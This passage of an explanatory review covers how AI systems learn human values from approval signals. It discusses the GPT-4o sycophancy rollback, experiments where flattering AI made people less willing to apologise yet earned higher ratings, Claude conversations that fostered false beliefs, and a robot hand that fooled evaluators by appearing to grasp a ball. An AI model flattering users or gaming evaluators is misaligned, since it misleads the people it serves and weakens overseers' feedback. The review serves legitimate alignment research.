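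Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. Those trials couldn't expose the problem because they measured much the same approval that the thumbs data had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to win it through sycophancy would still do well.

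OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

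The people who tried the update seem to have liked it, so this is mainly a case of empty signals. It is weaker evidence about thumbs data than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report a comparison between versions with and without that data.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both how much people liked advice about personal conflicts and how it affected them. In one part, 1,605 people were asked to imagine themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

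In the live discussions, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger and in the same directions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

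People who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a human, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute about as much. A system that monitored its users' trust would therefore miss some of its influence on them.

The comparison was between two extremes, though. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, with the same title, gives the instructions for the live discussions. The flattering version was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Because no version was balanced, people may prefer flattery to condemnation without preferring it to a fair answer. Some people in the live study may also have been in the right, in which case the critical version would have led them to make apologies they did not owe.

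The flattering version was realistic. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. On average, the models sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which people on Reddit had judged the user to be at fault.

The high ratings are probably poor evidence of what people value. Participants did prefer the flattering answers, but many presumably also value getting on with their friends and families. A more direct test of approval on reflection would be whether they still preferred the flattery after learning what the experiment was about, but Cheng and colleagues did not report this.

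Some evidence about later judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It looked for conversations that might disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or leading them to act against their own values. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and said when to send them, and users seemed to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

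The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern changed where there were signs that the harm had happened:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Risk of disempowerment, of any of the three kinds | Higher |
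| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had taken over a moral judgement that was not their own | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Users can report a harm in a rating only if they have noticed it. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them sometimes came back regretting it and said "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a conspiracy theory mostly went on believing it, and some thanked Claude. Asking for ratings later would help detect messages that people regret the next day, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

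Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of harm. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they can't show what the same users would have thought of a different answer.

A reward model doesn't have to copy the users' bias. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering. Training on more than immediate approval may have removed most of the reward model's bias towards such answers, but it did not create a bias against them.

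The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It rose gradually and within every high-risk topic, so neither a single model release nor a change in topics fully explains the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

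Newer work finds that human approval favours agreement less than these cases of sycophancy might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of people's choices between answers and used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was.

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
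|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreement is also often the right response, for instance when the user is correct, and much of the preference for agreeable answers came from such cases. The collections differed most on mistaken moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate on these claims was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Approval evidently depends on who gives it and what question they think they are answering. A Chatbot Arena voter may choose the answer they enjoy, while an annotator in a study of values may choose the one they think is right.

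A small bias can still become a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model against a reward model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of an answer y from π_base(y) to

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Sycophancy increases if and only if sycophantic answers have, on average, a larger value of exp(β × r) than answers that correct the user. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to having a higher average reward. When it is strong, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can be enough.

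When one of two answers in HH-RLHF was more agreeable, paid workers preferred it by odds of 35.5 to 24.9, or about 1.43 to one. Suppose a reward model learned only this preference, and the original model gave in to a user's false claim 20% of the time. Each unit of β would multiply the odds of giving in by 1.43, so the model would give in 26% of the time at a β of 1, 60% at 5 and 90% at 10. These figures exaggerate the danger, because a real reward model also rewards accuracy and the workers' preference includes appropriate agreement. By the same arithmetic, ratings that favoured correction even slightly would make the model less sycophantic.

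The result also depends on how often the original model gave in. If it did so only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise the rate to less than 6%. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

That penalty can't remove sycophancy the model already had, and there may be a lot of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three openly documented models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and then trains on preferences. Each model took three tests of sycophancy, and preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, the model had reached at least 92% of its final score before preference training began. On a test of how far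 models protect the user's self-image, for example, SmolLM3 scored 41% after learning to predict text, 77% after imitating example answers and 74% after preference training.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two forms of sycophancy with different origins. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested alongside the question, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user merely objected to it. Every model with further training abandoned correct answers more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

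Deferring to a professor can be sensible, and the habit seems to come from human writing. Giving in to an objection that offers no reasons is closer to what Yudkowsky feared from a machine that values agreement, but Yao and colleagues also found it in models trained only to imitate example answers. Approval may have already shaped those examples. OpenAI says its own examples come from people or existing models, so they could reflect what the writers expected users to like, or what an older model had learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples.

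These models were all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results don't show how much more sycophantic a large model becomes when a company trains it on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did, but they do mean that sycophancy alone isn't evidence that an assistant's developers trained it too hard on approval.

Removing human ratings would not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using a language model as the judge, with instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

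They also tested 14 finished models on claims that needed correcting, such as a mistaken fact or an unfair view of somebody else. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse. This is a problem for value learning because whatever a machine learns about its owner's values amounts to such a profile. An assistant that has learned its owner hates criticism should word a correction gently, but it might instead leave the correction out.

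## Combining several signals into one estimate

Smiles, clicks, purchases and thumbs-up can all mislead a machine, but not all about the same things. Someone may give a thumbs-up because they were flattered, or smile to be polite to a guest. A machine that has both signals might therefore learn something that neither shows alone. Some researchers treat every signal as evidence about one hidden reward function and combine the evidence with Bayes' rule. Others estimate liking, wanting and approving separately, then merge the estimates by a rule that somebody has to choose.

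### Treating every reaction as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take the softmax model that IRL applies to actions and extend it to almost anything a person does in front of a robot. To interpret a reaction, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, then

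P(c | r, C) = exp(b × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(b × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the person's reward function, b is the degree of rationality, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

A person who switches a robot off chooses to have it stop where it is instead of finishing its task, so they evidently prefer that it stop. Suppose a robot is carrying crisps to its owner, and the delivery is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to him, while stopping is worth 0. With b = 1, he would press the off switch 27% of the time if he values the delivery and 73% of the time if he doesn't. A press therefore raises the probability that he doesn't want the crisps from 50% to 73%. If he later takes an apple worth 0 instead of the crisps, the same calculation raises it to 88%.

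The choice set also matters for language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so a scolding may mean "worse than expected" rather than "bad". The state of a room can also reflect people's choices. If nobody has walked on a carpet that lies on the shortest route, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

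To combine signals, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, with a separate b for each kind of signal. A signal with a b of zero has no influence on the estimate, and one with a large b dominates it. The robot can't infer these values from behaviour alone, so it needs another source for them. Multiplying assumes that the errors in different signals are unrelated once we know the reward function. If annoyance with the robot made the owner both press the switch and refuse the crisps, the second signal adds less information than the robot calculates.

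A deeper assumption is that every signal reflects the same reward function. Suppose the owner is on a diet. He smiles at the crisps but says he would rather not have them. If the two signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. The robot then has the same estimate for a man who is torn about crisps as for someone it has never observed.

Jeon and colleagues tested combinations of feedback on small maps with simulated people. Complete demonstrations of the right route narrowed down the reward function fastest at first, and comparisons between two routes became more useful later, for settling the fine details. Using both led to smaller losses on new maps than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment measured the most information each kind of feedback can carry.

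The researchers also point out that when a person can press a switch, push the robot's arm or speak to it, their choice among these gives the robot information. If they press the switch, that suggests a small push would not have been enough.

### Working back from a face to a desire

People combine actions and facial expressions when they interpret each other, and psychologists have tested whether they do so roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) told online participants about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. Grace may want John to live or to die, and may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated how plausible each combination of belief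 and desire was.

Observers could tell what Grace wanted but mostly not what she had believed. When they also saw her face before she learned the outcome, they worked out both. If she looked happy beforehand and sad afterwards, for example, she had presumably expected something else.

In another version, Grace puts white powder in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. The model for this case combines her action with her face:

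P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

B and D are her belief and desire, A is her action, O is the outcome, and R₀ and R₁ are her expressions before and after she learns the outcome. The third factor is the planner from inverse reinforcement learning, which gives the probability of her action given her belief and desire. The first two factors similarly give the probabilities of her expressions.

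The model's inferences correlated with participants' ratings at 0.95 or more in all the main experiments. Without the faces, the correlation fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. Without the action, it fell from 0.99 to 0.84 in one of the coffee experiments, and the drop in the other was too small to be reliable. A model that learned to predict participants' answers directly from features of the event, without modeling Grace's mind, reached a correlation of only 0.58 on new cases.

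These correlations show that people are consistent, which is different from being right. Wu and colleagues got the model's probabilities by asking other participants how likely each expression or action would be for someone in a given state of mind. The faces were also staged, mostly by blending photographs of standard expressions, so they were much clearer than the faces people make at dinner. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review of this kind of research, distinguishes the emotion e from the expression x that an observer sees. The observer then has to add up over all the emotions that might lie behind the expression:

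P(b, d | x, o) ∝ Σₑ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here b is a belief, d is a desire and o is the outcome. If people often feel pleased without smiling, P(x | e), the probability of an expression given an emotion, is similar for different emotions, so the expression is weak evidence about the desire.

Participants also made a systematic error that a value learner could easily copy. In one condition, Grace wanted John to live but put what she believed to be poison in his coffee. When he survived, she looked happy and surprised. From her expression and action, participants correctly concluded that she wanted him to live, but wrongly concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. They attributed a false belief to her rather than accept that she had acted against her own wishes. Wu and colleagues note that people do act against their wishes under coercion, addiction and compulsion.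 An assistant that reasoned like these participants might conclude that an unhappy drinker does not know what alcohol does to him.

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, worked in the other direction, using inferred preferences to predict emotions. They used a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, about ending up worse or better off than the other player, and about looking greedy or fair. It then compares the outcome with these preferences and with what the player expected, and predicts the intensity of 20 emotions.

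The model's predictions matched those of 1,512 human observers at 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the model left out what a player's choice revealed about preferences, and to 0.66 when it used only money. Observers expected a player who split the pot to feel about as much joy as one who stole twice the money, which money alone can't explain.

It was harder to predict how reactions would differ between people such as a software engineer and a doctor volunteering abroad. Agreement on those differences was 0.44 for the full model and about 0.1 for the simpler versions. Houlihan and colleagues compared the model only with observers' expectations, not players' feelings, so it may have learned observers' stereotypes of engineers. Such a model could help a value learner because it supplies a likelihood. A machine that can predict how its owner would react under each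 possible set of preferences can compare those predictions with the owner's actual reaction.

### Keeping liking, wanting and approving apart

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots wanted to avoid squeezing conflicting motives into one reward function from the start. Borrowing from economics, voting theory and constitutional law, they listed properties that a good rule for combining liking, wanting and approving might have:

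- **Unanimity.** If one state beats another on all three scores, it also beats it overall.
- **Veto.** Approval, or a fixed set of values that works like a constitution, can overrule the rest.
- **Inequality aversion.** The rule avoids states that score very well on one count and very badly on another.

Their example is a man with a sweet tooth who is on a diet. He may see sugar and eat it, see it and abstain, or never see it. The scores in the first three rows below are invented, and the other rows show the results of applying different rules to them.

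| Score or rule | Ate sugar | Saw it and abstained | Never saw it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 6 | −4 | 1 | Ate sugar |
| Wanting | 8 | −6 | 0 | Ate sugar |
| Approving | −8 | 7 | 6 | Abstained |
| Minimum of the three | −8 | −6 | 0 | Never saw it |
| Average | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.3 | Never saw it |
| Average, with liking doubled | 4.0 | −2.3 | 2.7 | Ate sugar |
| Average, with each scale stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.62 | Ate sugar |

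Wanting alone predicts what the man will probably do if he sees the sugar. Approval alone gives an odd result, because he approves slightly more of resisting temptation than of never facing it. A machine that maximised his approval would leave a bowl of sweets on his desk so that he could refuse them. The minimum and the average of the two signals both favour keeping the sugar out of sight, which seems sensible.

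But the average gives this result only because of the units. Neither a smile nor a rating determines how many points of liking equal one point of approval. If the machine measures liking in units half as large, every liking score doubles and the average favours eating the sugar, even though nothing about the man has changed.

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots saw that the scores need a common scale and proposed normalising them. The last row of the table does this by giving the best state on each scale a 1 and the worst a 0. Doubling the liking scores no longer changes the result, but sugar now wins, and the result depends on which other states are on the list. Suppose we add a lavish dinner that the man would enjoy far more than sugar (16), has no urge to seek out (−6), and disapproves of just as much (−8). The dinner comes last, but it widens the range of liking scores so much that sugar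 drops to 0.50 and never seeing sugar wins again with 0.54. This violates what voting theorists call independence from irrelevant alternatives, one of the properties the team had taken inspiration from.

More elaborate rules also have problems. The team suggests adding up the squared distance of each score from 100 and picking the state with the smallest total. This is meant to penalise states with uneven scores, but when scores are as small as these, it ranks states almost exactly as the average does. Another rule uses the minimum if that is below −5, otherwise the approval score if that is below 0, and otherwise the average. It ranks never seeing the sugar highest, even when liking is doubled.

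This last rule can violate unanimity, although the team believed that it has all three properties. A state with scores of −4, −4 and −1 has a minimum above −5 and an approval below 0, so its overall score is −1. A state with scores of −3, −3 and 1 is higher on all three scores, but it passes both thresholds, so it gets the average, −1.7, and ranks below the first state.

The team did not think one rule would suit every case. They suggested asking people how they want their own motives weighed, giving more weight to whichever score a machine can measure most accurately, or fitting the rule to people's satisfaction in hindsight. The first option in effect uses people's approval to choose the rule. Weighting by accuracy is also doubtful, because a machine can record what a man eats far more accurately than what he approves of, so it would favor the sugar he eats even if he disapproves of eating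 it. Satisfaction in hindsight adds new evidence, but people may be satisfied because they never found out what went wrong.

### Using rare signals to interpret clicks

Recommendation systems have this problem in practice, because they collect billions of clicks but very few deliberate judgements. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats whether a user values a post as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and each kind of engagement as evidence about it. To give the variable a meaning, the paper uses an anchor, a rare and explicit signal whose relation to value the designer claims to know. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) notes that a "show me less of this" button is a natural choice of anchor.

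An invented example shows how an anchor can change the meaning of a click. Suppose users reply to 20% of all posts and like 20%, so both reactions look equally good. Among posts where users pressed the button, however, they replied to 30% and liked only 2%. If users press the button only on worthless posts, and pressing it is otherwise unrelated to replying or liking, these are the rates for all worthless posts. If half of all posts are valuable, users must reply to 10% of the valuable ones and like 38%. A reply then lowers the probability that a post was valuable from 50% to 25%, while a like raises it to 95%.

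This would help with the angry political tweets that drew replies from people who did not want to see them. But people who have just written a furious reply may be more likely to notice the button, which would make replies look worse than they are. The anchor also defines what the system learns, and Milli, Belli and Hardt say that designers can give "value" subtly different meanings by choosing a different anchor. A button that people press in irritation probably measures liking, whereas a survey the next morning would come closer to measuring approval.

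Other models split value into parts. *Recommendation and Temptation* distinguishes how much an item enriches a user from how much it tempts them. Estimating these requires assumptions about what users could be doing instead. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes a system for short videos that separates how much people watch, how readily they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. A comment can then count as strong engagement without counting as praise. The system still needs a single score to rank the videos, so its designers have to decide how to weight these quantities, as with the dieter's robot.

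Whether users later return may also indicate what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users as having an impulsive side and a deliberate one. In their model, a platform can increase engagement for a while by appealing to impulse, until the deliberate side decides to quit altogether. Agarwal and colleagues assume that satisfying content makes people more likely to come back over the long run, while the pull of content that is merely gripping fades quickly. They use the timing of visits to tell these two effects apart.

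Returning to a site takes more deliberation than scrolling through it, so return visits are probably better evidence of what people value than time spent on the site. They would still mislead a machine about addicts, and about the students who kept using TikTok while wishing it did not exist.

### Whether more signals weaken the Goodhart effect

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots claim that adding more proxies for happiness reduces the impact of the Goodhart effect. The earlier calculation with 100 possible answers can test this. Let the true value of an answer have a standard deviation of 1, and let each proxy have an error with a standard deviation of 3. The machine averages n proxies and picks the answer with the highest average. If the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

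9 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

The average true value of the winning answer is then:

| Number of proxies | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1.77 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 1.07 | 0.79 |

The claim is right if the proxies' errors are independent. Combining nine such proxies more than doubles the value of the answer that scores highest, and with enough of them the machine would find the best answer every time. But if half of the error variance is shared, even an unlimited number of proxies does worse than three independent ones.

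Many errors are shared by several signals, so averaging the signals does not remove them. Ratings, trust and willingness to return all rose together in the experiments on flattery, so a machine that averaged them would still have favoured flattery. OpenAI's user trials of its sycophantic update failed to catch the problem for the same reason.

False beliefs have the same effect. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people praised it because it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Their smiles and written comments would presumably have been just as favourable, because those also depend on what people thought they saw.

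Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believes. If the model shows that the evaluator thought the robot grasped the ball, the machine can credit the praise to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball. They prove that this can recover what the evaluator values, up to an ambiguity that disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different scenes vary enough. The proof assumes that the machine has a correct model of those beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement and suggest that large AI models could supply a good enough substitute, but they did not test this suggestion.

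The table also assumes that all the proxies measure the same thing. Averaging nine thermometers makes sense because there is only one temperature. But the dieter's smile and his disapproval may be accurate measures of different things, in which case their average wouldn't describe either one.

### Asking when the signals disagree

A machine with several signals can at least detect when they conflict and ask the person, as Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots suggest. Suppose two signals each show correctly 80% of the time whether someone wants something done, and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 94% of cases. When they disagree, either is equally likely to be right. If the machine asks the person in those cases, and the answers are right 90% of the time, its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 93%, but it has to ask in about a third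 of all cases.

If the two signals always make the same errors, they never disagree, so the machine never asks. Its accuracy stays at 80%, even though each signal seems to confirm the other. Agreement between closely related signals is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

The machine also has to choose what to ask. Jeon and colleagues' rule is to pick the kind of feedback expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function the most, after allowing for the trouble it causes. Asking the dieter whether he enjoys sugar wouldn't help, because he would say yes whatever he thinks about his diet. Asking whether the robot should keep sugar out of sight would do more to distinguish between the things he might want. It also covers an option he no longer has once the bowl is in front of him.

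Asking people to settle a conflict between what they like and what they approve of tends to count their approval twice, because their answer is itself a statement, and statements tend to reflect what people approve of. The answer may also depend on the time of day, as with the student and her phone.

### Whether values are preferences at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's preferences are the wrong target for alignment, even if we estimate them better. A reward function gives every outcome a number, which implies that any two outcomes can be compared, but people may have no way to weigh, say, a pleasant evening against their health. People also construct their preferences from reasons and from ideas such as kindness or self-respect, which the number leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with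 the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Whether a robot serves the sugar, hides it or leaves it on the table, it acts as if it had compared the options. A defender of reward functions could point this out, but the robot can make that single decision without assuming exact weights. Suppose the dieter can say only that liking should count for between half and twice as much as the other two scores. Over that whole range, never seeing the sugar beats seeing it and abstaining. Eating it beats never seeing it only if liking counts for more than 1.2 times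 as much. The robot can therefore rule out leaving the bowl on his desk for him to resist, but it can't yet tell whether to serve the sugar or hide it.

People also disagree about a good assistant's standards, such as whether it should hide the sugar from an adult who hasn't asked for that. Negotiating a standard means collecting people's judgements, which share the usual weaknesses of statements. But people can discuss such a standard openly and in advance, which they can't do with weights that a machine has inferred from their faces.

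De Font-Reaulx has a narrower objection. He keeps a number for each outcome but argues that a utility function leaves out why people value things. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL system that observes only her visit to the clinic may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

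where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose having the flu is worth −50 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value falls to zero. A system that had stored only the 3 would keep booking appointments.

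This structure also lets a machine infer values that nobody has shown it. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values. Defenders of IRL can answer that many of their methods already model consequences and could include such links, and he agrees that the tools exist. However, his approach explains what people approve of better than what they want. A craving for something a person no longer enjoys isn't a means to anything else they value, so no chain of reasons would predict it. He also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

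Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the preferences all these methods try to learn keep changing. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and argue that AI systems change every layer as people use them. They would judge a system by how it influences people's preferences over time, and one of their tests is whether people endorse the changes on reflection. This test would catch an assistant whose user regrets his new preferences. It would be less useful if the assistant had spent a year persuading him to give up his diet, because by then he would probably say he approved.
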